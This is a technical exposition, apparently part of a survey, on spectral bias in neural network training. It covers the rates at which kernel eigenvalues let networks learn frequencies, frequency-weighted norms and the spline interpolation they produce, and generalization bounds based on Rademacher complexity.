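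Fitting the quickly learned components takes less width than fitting everything. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*. The width and number of examples their theorem requires depend on the smallest eigenvalue among the components of interest, not the smallest of the whole kernel matrix. A network too narrow to fit all the labels can therefore still learn the low-frequency part of the target.

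### Stopping early

After time t, training has recovered a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of each component, where λ is the component's eigenvalue. Stopping early therefore keeps the components with large eigenvalues almost intact and shrinks the others. In the two-frequency example, stopping at 9.2 units recovers 99% of the slow wave and 68% of the fast one. Stopping at 2 units recovers 63% and 22%.

Stopping early helps if the components learned slowly are mostly noise. Suppose the true function is cos x, but the labels follow cos x + ½ cos 3x. Training from zero to convergence reproduces the labels exactly and has a mean squared error of 0.125 against the true function. The error is lowest, at 0.028, after about 4.2 units of time. If the cos 3x term belongs to the true function, stopping then leaves 59% of it unlearned.

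*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) showed a similar effect in a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, half of which had randomly changed labels. Accuracy on correctly labeled test images first rose sharply and then fell as the network memorized the wrong labels. This result fits the explanation, but the experiment did not measure the frequencies of the signal or the noise.

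### When the components are waves

The derivation so far holds for any kernel and says nothing about frequency. The link to frequency comes from symmetry. Suppose that inputs lie on a circle and that the kernel depends only on the difference u = x − x'. Averaging cos ωx' against the kernel means averaging

k(u) cos(ωx − ωu) = k(u) (cos ωx cos ωu + sin ωx sin ωu)

over u. The kernel is symmetric in u, so the sine term averages to zero. What remains is cos ωx multiplied by the average of k(u) cos ωu. So every wave is an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is a Fourier coefficient of the kernel.

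Fully connected networks with Gaussian initial weights have this symmetry at infinite width, because these weights favour no direction in the input space. For inputs on a sphere, the kernel depends only on the angle between x and x'. If the data are uniformly distributed on the sphere, the kernel's eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) note in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* that this holds at any depth.

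Convolutional networks have a different symmetry because they apply the same weights at every position in an image. *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* (Geifman, Galun and colleagues, 2022) proved that when inputs are suitably normalized, the kernels' eigenfunctions are products of spherical harmonics, each defined over the channels of one pixel.

Symmetry determines the eigenfunctions but not the order of their eigenvalues. That depends on the shape of the kernel.

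### Rates in ReLU networks

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained hidden weights and biases, and fixed output weights. On the circle its kernel is

k(u) = (1 + cos u)(π − |u|)/(4π), for u between −π and π

Apart from a common factor, the eigenvalue is 1/ω² for odd frequencies from 3 upward and (ω² + 1)/(ω² − 1)² for even ones. The table uses the paper's formulas to compare learning times, with the time for frequency 1 set to 1 in each column.

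| Frequency | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 20 | never |
| 4 | 30 | 16 |
| 5 | 56 | never |
| 10 | 217 | 120 |

The quadratic growth comes from a corner in the kernel at u = 0. The corner exists because the derivative of ReLU jumps at zero, which gives the kernel a π − |u| term. The Fourier coefficients of a function with such a corner fall as 1/ω².

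Odd frequencies from 3 upward are missing because ReLU is the sum of a linear and an even function, max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. A network with one hidden layer and no biases is therefore a linear function plus an even one. Neither part contains these frequencies, so the network can't represent cos 3x, for example. Adding biases solves the problem even if they start at zero, because the derivative with respect to a bias is a step function, which contains all odd frequencies.

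Basri and colleagues trained only the output weights of a bias-free network on 51 points from cos 3θ. The network fit every point using even frequencies, but interpolated poorly between the points. When they trained the hidden weights instead, using gradient descent, the network could not fit the training points for odd frequencies of 3 or higher.

They also measured how long networks took to reduce the error on a single wave to 5%. On the circle, the time grew as ω^1.94 both for the network with biases and for a network with five hidden layers of 256 neurons, and as ω^2.11 for a residual network with ten such layers. With the cross-entropy loss, which the theory does not cover, the exponent was 2.34. The deep networks' agreement with the theory suggests that the predicted rates are useful for networks much narrower than the proofs require, although the targets were very simple.

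In another demonstration, a network learning two waves, with frequencies 4 and 14, fit the slower one after 50 epochs (passes through the data) but needed about 22,000 to fit both. That is about 440 times as many epochs, whereas the two eigenvalues above differ by a factor of only about 15. The demonstration shows that the network learned the lower frequency first, but it doesn't test the predicted rates.

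In higher dimensions, high frequencies take even longer to learn. For inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* proves that the nonzero eigenvalues of the bias-free kernel, with both layers trained, eventually fall as ω^(−d), where ω is now the degree of the harmonic. If only the output weights are trainable, the eigenvalues fall faster, as ω^(−d−2), because that kernel is smoother at u = 0. Training the hidden layer therefore reduces the bias against high frequencies.

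These rates apply when the degree is much larger than d, but for images it is usually much smaller. For this case, Cao and colleagues found a lower bound on the eigenvalues that falls by a factor of about d with each additional degree.

Counting the harmonics of each degree gives an upper limit on how fast they can be learned. The eigenvalues, counted once for each harmonic, add up to k(x, x), which is the same at every point of the sphere. With 1,000 input dimensions there are 1,000 harmonics of degree 1, about 500,000 of degree 2 and about 167 million of degree 3. Harmonics of the same degree have the same eigenvalue, so no harmonic of degree 3 can have a rate above k(x, x) divided by 167 million. A data set would also need at least 167 million examples to determine all the harmonics of degree 3.

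Cao and colleagues tested the learning order on functions of ten inputs that combined harmonics of degrees 1, 2 and 4. A network with 4,096 hidden neurons trained on 1,000 examples fit the components from lowest to highest degree, even when the higher-degree components had larger amplitudes.

In high dimensions, the function a network learns early in training can be almost linear in its inputs. *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proved this for networks with one hidden layer and inputs whose coordinates are independent up to a linear transformation. When only the hidden weights are trainable, the width needs to be only slightly more than proportional to the input dimension, and the network may leave the linear regime later in training. In an experiment with 50 input dimensions and 20,000 training examples, the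 network and a linear model had indistinguishable losses for the first 1,000 steps, after which only the network continued to improve.

Depth mainly affects how fast a network learns low frequencies. Basri, Galun and colleagues found numerically that the eigenvalues of deep networks fall at the same rate as those of shallow ones at high frequencies, but less steeply at low frequencies. A deep network learns frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5. It can also learn odd frequencies without biases. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) proves that, with biases, the eigenvalues fall no faster than ω^(−d) for any number of layers.

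The activation function has a larger effect. Infinitely smooth activations such as tanh give a kernel without a corner, so its eigenvalues fall faster than any power of ω. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) accordingly describes the bias as weaker for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, which can produce kinks. It also notes that a strong bias makes targets with important high-frequency patterns hard to learn.

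### Uneven data

The inputs in practical data sets are not uniformly distributed on a sphere. When they have a density p(x), the average in the error equation gives more weight to regions with many examples, which changes the eigenfunctions.

Basri, Galun and colleagues solved the problem for the ReLU kernel with biases on the circle, with a density that is constant on each of several arcs. An eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ is then a wave whose frequency on an arc of density p is

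ω = √(p/(πλ))

Rearranging gives λ = p/(πω²), so the speed of training is proportional to the density and inversely proportional to the square of the frequency. On an arc with four times the density, a wave of twice the frequency is learned at the same speed. Fitting a single wave over the whole circle takes time proportional to ω²/p*, up to logarithmic factors, where p* is the lowest density.

They tested this on three arcs with densities in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and measured learning speeds in the ratio 1 : 1.96 : 3.89. On an ordinary sphere with two halves of different density, the ratios fell short of the prediction. With densities of 1 : 4, for example, the network learned the denser half only about three times as fast. The researchers attribute the shortfall to sensitivity to sampling, but their theory for spheres is only a conjecture based on simulations.

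Early stopping is less effective when data are unevenly distributed. By the time the network has learned a low-frequency signal in a sparse region, it may already have fit high-frequency noise in a dense one, so no single stopping time suits both regions.

The general preference for low frequencies seems to persist when the training data are unevenly distributed. Cao and colleagues repeated their experiment with three nonuniform distributions, for which spherical harmonics are no longer exact eigenfunctions, and the network still fit the lower-degree harmonics faster. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) uses a quadrature rule (a weighted sum over the data points that approximates an integral) to prove that the bias exists for nonuniform training data.

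### The order depends on the features

A model can be linear in its parameters without learning low frequencies first. If the second feature of the two-frequency model is s cos 3x, the high-frequency wave is learned at the rate s²/2. With s = 1, both waves have the rate 1/2, so neither is learned first. With s = 2, the error in the high-frequency wave falls to 1% of its initial value in 2.3 units of time, while the error in the low-frequency wave takes 9.2.

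*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that training favours the principal modes of the data, the directions in which the inputs or features vary most, and that the preference for low frequencies is a special case. In its toy example, a layer of random waves feeds the network. If the frequencies of these waves are centred on zero, the network learns low frequencies first, but if they are centred on another value μ, it learns frequencies near μ before low ones.

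*Is the Frequency Principle always valid?* (2025) also finds that networks usually learn low frequencies first, but that frequency alone does not determine the order, for example when someone deliberately adds high-frequency terms. The order's dependence on other factors can be used to reduce the bias, and *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) describes a substantial line of work that does this by transforming a network's inputs or activations.

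### Capacity, speed and mixing

*General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (Wang and Gu, 2026) studied the order in which frequencies are learned by any model that is a weighted sum of finitely many fixed functions. A linearized network is such a model, apart from its fixed initial output. The training loss was the squared error integrated over a box, so it covered every point in the box.

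The features need not be waves, so they followed the error at each frequency directly. If e_ω(t) is the error at frequency ω after t steps, then

e_ω(t+1) = (1 − ηD_ω) e_ω(t) − η Σ_ν K_ων e_ν(t)

where the sum runs over all other frequencies ν. The coefficient D_ω is the damping, which measures how strongly the error at a frequency reduces itself. The numbers K_ων describe mixing, through which the error at one frequency changes the error at another. Mixing is absent only if every wave is an eigenfunction.

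Wang and Gu showed that the damping is a product:

damping = capacity × speed

A wave's capacity is the fraction of its squared length that the model can represent. Its speed is the average of the eigenvalues over that part. In the two-frequency model, training never fits cos 2x because its capacity is 0. It fits cos 3x, which has capacity 1, but slowly because its speed is low.

A small response at high frequencies can look like slow learning even when the cause is limited capacity. Wang and Gu proved, under assumptions on how fast the Fourier coefficients of the features and the target fall, that a model started at zero captures a vanishing fraction of the target's amplitude at very high frequencies, however long it trains. In a fixed finite model, the learning speed can't fall below the smallest positive eigenvalue, so this limit must come from capacity.

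In one of their own experiments, they fit functions of one, two and three variables with orthonormal Legendre polynomials, which are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. After 2,000 steps, the model had reached a fraction of the target's amplitude that was 4.1, 2.3 and 6.0 times as large, respectively, in the low-frequency band as in the high-frequency band. But all eigenvalues are 1 for an orthonormal family, so with η = 0.01 every component is the same fraction, 1 − 0.99^t, of the way to its limit after t steps. These ratios therefore come entirely from capacity and would have been the same after one step.

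Orthonormal sines and cosines removed even this gap. The target contained only waves that the model could represent, so all frequencies had capacity 1 and speed 1. The measured progress was the same at every frequency in one, two and three dimensions, up to rounding error.

An order appears when the eigenvalues differ enough. For a single wave as the target, Wang and Gu measured the time until the part of the error that training can remove falls to a fraction ε. They derived upper and lower bounds on this time from the eigenvalues and their weights in the wave. If the upper bound for one wave is below the lower bound for another, training must learn the first one sooner. For sufficiently small steps, it is enough that the speed of the slower wave is less than κ(ε) times the harmonic mean of the faster wave's eigenvalues, where

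κ(ε) = ln(1/ε) / (ln(1/ε) + 1 + 1/(eε))

and e is the base of natural logarithms. The harmonic mean gives extra weight to small eigenvalues, which delay the end of training.

In the two-frequency model, the ratio of the speeds is 1/4. For ε = 0.1, κ is 0.33, so the condition guarantees that training learns cos x first. For ε = 0.01, κ is 0.11 and the condition fails, although training still learns cos x first. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is not very sharp when ε is small.

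Tests of the bounds used Legendre polynomials and, separately, sines and cosines with smaller weights at higher frequencies. The polynomials were not rescaled to length 1, so those of higher degree are shorter and have smaller eigenvalues. Of the 496 pairs among 32 frequencies, the bounds determined the order of 206 with the polynomials and 317 with the weighted sines and cosines, and the lower frequency came first in every one of these pairs. In one two-dimensional comparison with the polynomials, the lower frequency took 44 steps and the higher one 3,090.

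These experiments trained each wave separately. When a target contains several waves, mixing can complicate the order. Uneven data cause mixing even in the two-frequency model. Suppose the input density is proportional to 1 + cos 2x, so that most examples are near 0 and π. Writing e₁ and e₃ for the errors in the coefficients of cos x and cos 3x, the error equation becomes

de₁/dt = −(3/4) e₁ − (1/4) e₃

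de₃/dt = −(1/16) e₁ − (1/8) e₃

If the target is cos x and training starts at zero, e₃ is zero at first, but the error in e₁ immediately drives it upward. After about three units of time, the model contains a cos 3x term with amplitude 0.06, which later disappears. The error at one frequency can therefore grow while the total loss falls.

For this reason, Wang and Gu count a component of a mixed target as learned only once its error stays below the threshold. In one run, the target combined two waves of equal amplitude, one with 19 times the frequency of the other. With the polynomials, the lower frequency took 6 steps to learn and the higher one took 111. With the weighted waves, they took 8 and 47 steps. Their theorem for such targets also depends on the two amplitudes, and they note that a large difference in amplitude can change the order in which the frequencies are learned.

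## The frequency-weighted norm of the final solution

The previous section derived learning rates for training inputs that cover the whole domain evenly. With only a few training points, many functions fit the data, and the same rates determine which of them training reaches. The linear frequency principle model, which Yaoyu Zhang, Zhi-Qin John Xu, Tao Luo and Zheng Ma developed over three papers, describes how the rates do this. *Explicitizing an Implicit Bias of the Frequency Principle in Two-layer Neural Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the model, and Luo and colleagues derived it a year later for general activation functions. *Linear Frequency Principle Model to Understand the Absence of Overfitting* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a physics journal, gave a shorter version with different formulas.

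### One rate for each frequency

The Fourier transform f̂(ξ) of a function f gives the amplitude and phase of the wave with frequency ξ, so that f(x) = ∫ f̂(ξ) e^(2πiξ·x) dξ. For inputs with d coordinates, ξ is a vector. It points in the direction in which the wave varies, and its length is the number of cycles per unit of distance. The model is

∂f̂(ξ, t)/∂t = −γ(ξ) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, t) − yᵢ) e^(−2πiξ·xᵢ)

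where γ(ξ) is the rate of frequency ξ, a fixed positive number. (Luo and colleagues write the rate as γ², while the letter writes it as γ.)

The sum involves only the errors at the training points, so the target's values elsewhere don't affect it. The sum also doesn't shrink at high frequencies, even if the target is a single slow wave, so only a small γ keeps the fast waves small.

The two-frequency example follows the same equation, with two waves whose rates are 1 and ¼. With a single training point at x = 0, the sum is the same for both waves, so the first wave's coefficient changes four times as fast as the second's, as before.

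Transforming the model back to ordinary functions gives the kernel equation from the first section, with

k(x, x') = ∫ γ(ξ) e^(2πiξ·(x − x')) dξ

The model therefore describes linearized networks whose kernel depends only on the difference x − x', and γ is the Fourier transform of that kernel.

The integral for k(x, x) converges at high frequencies only if γ falls fast enough. If γ is a power of ‖ξ‖, it must fall faster than 1/‖ξ‖^d. If all frequencies had the same rate, the kernel would be an infinitely narrow spike, and training would change the function only at the training points. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a γ that grows as ‖ξ‖², for which the equation has no sensible solution when isolated training points drive it.

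### Why the limit minimises the frequency norm

Starting from an initial output f₀, the model converges to the solution of

minimize ∫ |ĥ(ξ) − f̂₀(ξ)|² / γ(ξ) dξ subject to h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example

The integral is the squared frequency norm of h − f₀. The proof uses the same right angle as the nearest-solution rule.

1. The kernel matrix K is positive definite because γ is positive and the training inputs are distinct, so the training errors decay exponentially to zero.
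2. Integrating the model over all time gives the total change in each amplitude,

   f̂∞(ξ) − f̂₀(ξ) = γ(ξ) Σᵢ cᵢ e^(−2πiξ·xᵢ)

   where cᵢ is minus the integral of the ith training error over time.
3. Let h be any other function that fits the data and has a finite frequency distance from f₀. The difference v = h − f∞ is zero at every training input.
4. Multiply v̂ by the complex conjugate of the change in step 2, divide by γ, and integrate. The rate γ cancels, which leaves

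   Σᵢ cᵢ ∫ v̂(ξ) e^(2πiξ·xᵢ) dξ = Σᵢ cᵢ v(xᵢ) = 0

5. In the frequency norm, v is therefore perpendicular to the change made by training. By Pythagoras' theorem, h is farther from f₀ than f∞ is.

The weight is exactly 1/γ because of the cancellation in step 4, so a frequency component that changes half as fast has twice the weight in the squared norm.

Luo and colleagues prove the result by dividing each amplitude by √γ(ξ). In these rescaled variables, the model is ordinary gradient flow, and the nearest-solution theorem for infinitely many parameters applies. They also prove a version for whole-number frequencies, with a sum in place of the integral. For the two-frequency example, the sum is a² + 4b², the squared kernel norm from the first section.

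### Rates for a wide ReLU network

To obtain γ for an actual network, Luo and colleagues start from

f(x, θ) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

with activation σ and independent random aⱼ, wⱼ and bⱼ. The input weights wⱼ point in all directions with equal probability, and the biases have mean zero and a large standard deviation σ_b.

The calculation is easiest to follow with one input and σ = ReLU. The derivative of a neuron's output with respect to its output weight is ReLU(wx + b), which has a single kink. Differentiating this function twice in x leaves a spike, whose Fourier amplitude is the same at every frequency. Each differentiation multiplies the amplitude by a factor proportional to ξ, so the amplitude of the kinked function falls as 1/ξ². The kernel multiplies two such derivatives, so the output weights contribute a 1/ξ⁴ term to the rate.

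The derivative with respect to the bias is the output weight a times a step function. Differentiating a step once gives a spike, so the step's Fourier amplitude falls as 1/ξ. The biases contribute the square of this amplitude, a term in 1/ξ².

A single neuron would also couple different frequencies, because a kink contains all of them. The random biases remove this coupling by placing the kinks at random positions, which gives the waves random relative phases. Averaging over Gaussian biases multiplies the coupling between the frequencies ξ and ξ' by e^(−2π²σ_b²(ξ − ξ')²/w²). If σ_b is large, only nearly equal frequencies stay coupled.

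With d inputs, a neuron varies only in the direction of its weight vector, so its Fourier transform is zero except on a line through the origin. The lines of all the neurons spread out evenly in every direction, and their density falls as 1/‖ξ‖^(d−1) with distance from the origin. This adds d − 1 to both exponents:

γ(ξ) = C · E[ r³ / (16π⁴‖ξ‖^(d+3)) + a²r / (4π²‖ξ‖^(d+1)) ]

Here r is the length of w, and E averages over the initial parameters. The constant C depends only on d and σ_b and affects only the speed of training.

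In the letter, Zhang and colleagues write each neuron as a σ(w·x + rc), with a trainable c in place of the bias. They also measure frequency in radians instead of cycles. Apart from a constant, their rate is

γ(ξ) = ⟨a² + r²⟩ / ‖ξ‖^(d+3) + ⟨a²r²⟩ / ‖ξ‖^(d+1)

where the angle brackets are also averages over the initial parameters. The exponents are the same, but the coefficients differ because the two parameterizations move the kink differently. In the letter's version, the kink is at distance |c| from the origin whatever the length of w. Changing r only rescales the neuron, as changing a does, and this adds the a² in the first numerator. In Luo and colleagues' version, changing the length of w also shifts the kink.

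These exponents agree with the rates on the sphere in the previous section. The powers there were d + 2 and d because the surface of a sphere in d dimensions is (d − 1)-dimensional.

For tanh, which has no kink, Luo and colleagues' rate with one input is proportional to

E[ (π²/r + 4π⁴a²ξ²/r³) / sinh²(π²ξ/r) ]

For a given r, this decays essentially as e^(−2π²ξ/r). If r = 1 and the frequency doubles from one cycle per unit of distance to two, the output-weight term falls by a factor of 16 for ReLU and about 370 million for tanh. Gaussian input weights slow the decay somewhat because a few neurons have a large r.

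### What the derivation leaves out

The formulas hold in the limit of infinite width. The approximation for spread-out biases has an error of order 1/σ_b³, while the rates themselves are of order 1/σ_b.

Luo and colleagues also omit the term that comes from the motion of the input weights, which contains derivatives of the transformed errors with respect to ξ. They drop it because it is too complicated to analyse and because the model predicts trained networks well without it. This omission is harder to justify in theory, since the term isn't small in general. With one input, the gradient with respect to w is x times the gradient with respect to b, so the two are equally large at x = 1. But both are proportional to a, so the dropped term matters little when the output weights start small.

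The letter's parameterization requires leaving out less, because it already accounts for changes in the length of w and misses only its rotation. With one input, w cannot rotate, so the letter's formula omits no terms.

### Linear and cubic splines

With one input, both powers correspond to familiar ways of drawing a curve through points. Differentiating a function multiplies its Fourier amplitudes by a factor proportional to ξ. If γ is proportional to 1/ξ², the squared frequency norm is therefore proportional to

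∫ (h'(x) − f₀'(x))² dx

Suppose the initial output is zero. The training data fix the total rise of h between two neighbouring training points, and the integral of the squared slope is smallest when the slope is constant. The solution is therefore the linear spline.

If γ is proportional to 1/ξ⁴, the second derivative takes the place of the first:

∫ (h''(x) − f₀''(x))² dx

From a zero start, the solution is then a cubic spline, whose slope and second derivative are continuous everywhere.

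For the training examples (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the linear spline is a tent, which equals 0.5 at x = ½ and stays at zero beyond x = 1. The cubic spline is 1 − (3/2)x² + ½|x|³ between −1 and 1, so it equals about 0.69 at x = ½. Beyond x = 1 it continues as a straight line with slope −1.5, because bending back toward zero would add to the penalty. At x = 2, the linear spline equals 0 and the cubic spline equals −1.5.

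A ReLU network generally has both powers. Write the rate as A/ξ⁴ + B/ξ², with ξ in radians per unit of distance. The weight in the norm is then

1/γ(ξ) = ξ⁴ / (A + Bξ²)

For long waves this weight is close to ξ⁴/A, the cubic-spline weight, and for short waves it is close to ξ²/B, the linear-spline weight. The two terms in the rate are equal at the wavelength 2π√(B/A). The fit looks like a cubic spline if the training points are much farther apart than this wavelength, and like a linear spline if they are much closer together.

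The letter's formula gives A = ⟨a² + r²⟩ and B = ⟨a²r²⟩. Doubling all the initial weights multiplies A by 4 and B by 16, which doubles the crossover wavelength. Larger initial weights therefore bring the fit closer to straight segments.

### Tests on trained networks

The three papers compare the predicted functions with trained networks. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues used 12 training points with one input variable. They first drew the output weights uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1 and the input weights from −0.25 to 0.25. The formula then gives a crossover wavelength of about 0.34, and the network learned a smooth curve. When they drew both kinds of weights from −2 to 2, the crossover wavelength was about 5.1, and the network learned a nearly piecewise linear function. In the smooth case, the model approximated the network well at 500 hidden neurons and almost perfectly at 16,000.

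In the letter, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 40,000 hidden neurons from two initializations. When ⟨a² + r²⟩ was much larger than ⟨a²r²⟩, the trained network and the model's prediction both nearly coincided with the cubic spline. When ⟨a² + r²⟩ was much smaller, both nearly coincided with the linear spline.

They also trained a network with 160,000 hidden neurons on the XOR problem, which has two inputs and four training points at the corners of a square. Only opposite corners share a label, so no linear function fits the data. The model predicted the network's output accurately over the whole square from −1 to 1. This test is useful because the model omits rotation of the input weights, which can matter only with two or more inputs.

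Luo and colleagues obtained similar agreement with 10,000 neurons on a problem with one input and 80,000 on XOR. With tanh, their network learned a smooth curve from both kinds of initialization, as the exponential decay implies.

These experiments support the description of the final function. They provide less evidence about how training reaches it, because the researchers computed the predictions by minimizing the frequency norm numerically rather than by following each frequency through time. The data sets are also very small and the networks very large, and the linear regime should hold best under these conditions.

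### A penalty on curvature

Hui Jin and Guido Montúfar, in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, proved a related result that doesn't require widely spread biases. For a ReLU network with one input and m hidden neurons, they showed that the trained output is within about 1/√m of the solution h of

minimize ∫ (h''(x) − f₀''(x))² / ζ(x) dx subject to fitting the data

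The function ζ depends only on the initialization. A neuron with input weight w and bias b has its kink at x = −b/w. If p(x) is the density of these kinks, then

ζ(x) = p(x) · E[w² | kink at x]

The factor 1/ζ determines how strongly the norm penalizes curvature at x. A ReLU network can bend only at the kinks of its neurons, and it bends there by changing their output weights. If ten identical neurons share a kink, each output weight has to change only a tenth as much as it would for a single neuron. Each squared change is then a hundredth as large, so the ten add up to a tenth of the single neuron's squared change. The penalty is therefore smaller where there are many kinks, and also where the input weights are large, because a given change in the output weight then bends the function more.

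For independent Gaussian weights and biases with standard deviations σ_w and σ_b,

ζ(x) = 2σ_w³σ_b³ / (π(σ_b² + σ_w²x²)²)

If both standard deviations are 1, curvature at x = 2 is penalized 25 times as heavily as at x = 0, so the trained function bends mostly near the origin and is straighter farther out. If σ_b is 10 instead, the penalty at x = 2 is only about 8% higher than at 0. The linear frequency principle model assumes spread-out biases, which make the density of kinks almost the same at every training point, so one weight per frequency is enough to describe the norm. When ζ varies, the penalty depends on position as well as frequency.

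Some initializations make ζ exactly constant over the data, such as drawing weights and biases uniformly from intervals around zero, with the bias interval wide enough relative to the weight interval. If its initial output is zero, the network then learns the natural cubic spline, whose second derivative is zero at the outermost data points. Jin and Montúfar also showed that a suitable distribution of kinks can produce any positive curvature penalty whose inverse has a finite integral. Someone who knows where the target bends most could therefore put more kinks there.

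The curvature penalty is zero for straight lines, but a network has to move its parameters to produce one. The theorem therefore applies to the training data after subtracting a particular linear function. In the experiments, this subtraction made little difference unless the linear part was large. With five training points and no added line, the gap between network and spline shrank as 1/√m. After the researchers added 10x + 10 to the labels, the gap stopped shrinking beyond about 1,280 neurons, though it was small by then.

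### Cubic or linear?

Jin and Montúfar's networks always learn some kind of cubic spline, while Zhang and colleagues' networks can also learn linear splines. The difference comes from where the factor 1/√m is.

In their letter, Zhang and colleagues put 1/√m in front of the sum and use output weights whose size doesn't depend on the width. The gradients with respect to output weights and biases are therefore of comparable size, and both powers of ξ can matter. Jin and Montúfar use the standard scaling, so their output weights start at about 1/√m. A bias affects the output only through its neuron's output weight, so the gradient with respect to the bias is also about 1/√m, while the gradient with respect to an output weight doesn't shrink as the width grows. Training all the parameters of a wide network is therefore almost the same as training only the output weights. For the linearized network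 under the squared loss, they proved that the outputs from these two ways of training differ by order 1/m at any given input, at every step of training.

Luo and colleagues' formula leads to the same conclusion. It gives a crossover wavelength of about 4.4/√m for Gaussian input weights with standard deviation 1 and output weights with standard deviation 1/√m. With m = 1,000 neurons, this is 0.14, so the linear-spline term affects only details finer than that.

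| Network with one input, zero initial output | Parameters that dominate training | Penalty | Trained function |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, prefactor 1/√m, small weights | output weights and lengths of input weights | ∫ (h'')² | cubic spline |
| ReLU, prefactor 1/√m, large weights | biases | ∫ (h')² | linear spline |
| ReLU, standard scaling, constant ζ | output weights | ∫ (h'')² | natural cubic spline |
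| ReLU, standard scaling, Gaussian start | output weights | ∫ (h'')²/ζ | cubic spline that bends more near zero |

Other activations change the derivative in the penalty. Jin and Montúfar proved this for activations that a differential operator turns into a spike, provided that scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by a power of that factor. For the squared ReLU, the operator is the third derivative (up to a constant), so the trained function is a spline of degree five. A step function needs only one derivative, which gives a linear spline. This also shows why biases lead to straight segments, since the gradient of a ReLU neuron with respect to its bias is a step function.

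Straight segments can also come from an explicit penalty on the squared weights of both layers. As Jin and Montúfar discuss, Savarese and colleagues showed in 2019 that this penalty favours functions with a small ∫ |h''| dx. Because h'' is not squared, a sharp bend adds no more to the integral than a gradual one with the same total change of slope, and a linear spline is one of the minimizers. This integral is not a kernel norm, and the result doesn't describe gradient descent in the linear regime.

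### More than one input

The power d + 3 in the frequency norm penalizes derivatives of order (d + 3)/2, which grows with the input dimension d from 2 for one input to 6.5 for ten. A function of ten inputs must be much smoother than a function of one input to have a finite norm. The order can also be fractional, and Luo and colleagues considered the resulting penalty hard to interpret as a specific kind of interpolation.

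Jin and Montúfar found a closed formula for the case in which only this power matters. They assumed that the input weights are uniform on the unit sphere and that the biases are uniform on an interval from −s to s, where s is at least the distance from the origin to the farthest training input. In the limit of infinite width, the change made by training is then

h(x) − f₀(x) = Σⱼ λⱼ ‖x − xⱼ‖³ + u·x + v

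with Σⱼ λⱼ = 0 and Σⱼ λⱼxⱼ = 0. This is a polyharmonic spline, a sum of identical radial bumps around the training inputs plus a linear function. For n examples, finding it takes n + d + 1 linear equations, however many neurons the network has. The exponent is 3 in every dimension because the Fourier transform of ‖x‖³ falls as 1/‖ξ‖^(d+3). By the same reasoning, the power d + 1 alone gives a sum of plain distances ‖x − xⱼ‖ plus a constant, which has a sharp point at each training input.

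For XOR with training points at (±1, ±1) and labels 1 and −1, the spline using cubed distances has a value of about 0.30 at (½, ½), and the spline using plain distances has a value of about 0.28. At (1, ½) the values are about 0.54 and 0.48. Because the two splines are so similar, XOR is a weak test of which power dominates, although it still tests the overall form of the model.

For general initializations, Jin and Montúfar's penalty is a weighted integral over all hyperplanes in the input space. A neuron with several inputs bends along a hyperplane instead of at a point, and the weight of each hyperplane again depends on how many neurons bend along it. In experiments with two inputs, the gap between trained networks and the predicted function also shrank as 1/√m.

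### The path of training

The spline description extends approximately to networks that haven't finished training. For one input, Jin and Montúfar showed that the output after t steps with learning rate η/m is close to the function h that minimizes

Σᵢ (h(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (1/(ηt)) ∫ (h''(x) − f₀''(x))² / ζ(x) dx

This is a smoothing spline, which may miss the data points if that makes the curve bend less. The penalty on curvature weakens as training continues, so early on the function can differ from the initial output by little more than a straight line, and later it bends enough to pass through every point. With several inputs, the equivalent is a polyharmonic smoothing spline.

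Gradient flow and the corresponding smoothing spline match closely at the beginning and end of training, but less closely in between. By time t, gradient flow has removed a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of an error pattern, while the spline removes λt/(1 + λt). These fractions are 9.5% and 9.1% at λt = 0.1, but 92% and 71% at λt = 2.5. A smoothing spline therefore separates quickly and slowly learned patterns less sharply than early stopping does.

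## What a small norm says about error on new data

A small norm alone doesn't make a function accurate on new data. In the two-frequency example, training from zero on the single input x = 0 gives the same function for the targets cos x and cos 3x. Any guarantee about error on new data therefore needs an assumption about the target as well as a rule for which function training selects.

### From selection to a bound

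Suppose the initial output is zero and the labels are exact values of a target f* with finite kernel norm Q. The trained function has the smallest kernel norm of all functions that fit the training data. The target is one of these functions, so the trained function's norm is at most Q.

The next step is to show that functions with norm at most Q form a limited class. The Rademacher complexity of the class is defined by giving each training input xᵢ a random sign τᵢ, either 1 or −1, and choosing the function h in the class that maximizes (1/n) Σᵢ τᵢ h(xᵢ). The complexity is the average of this maximum over all choices of signs. It is large if almost every random labelling has a function in the class that matches it.

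In a linearized network, h(x) = ∇f(x, θ₀) · v for some parameter change v of length at most Q. The maximum over v is therefore Q/n times the length of the vector Σᵢ τᵢ ∇f(xᵢ, θ₀). The cross terms in its squared length average to zero over the random signs, which leaves Σᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ). If k(x, x) never exceeds B², this sum is at most nB², so the complexity is at most QB/√n.

A standard theorem of learning theory turns this into a bound on the error. On average over random training sets, the error on new inputs exceeds the training error by at most twice the complexity of the losses. Both h and f* lie between −QB and QB, so the squared error changes at most 4QB times as fast as h does, and its complexity is at most 4QB times as large. Since the training error is zero,

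average mean squared error ≤ 8B²Q²/√n

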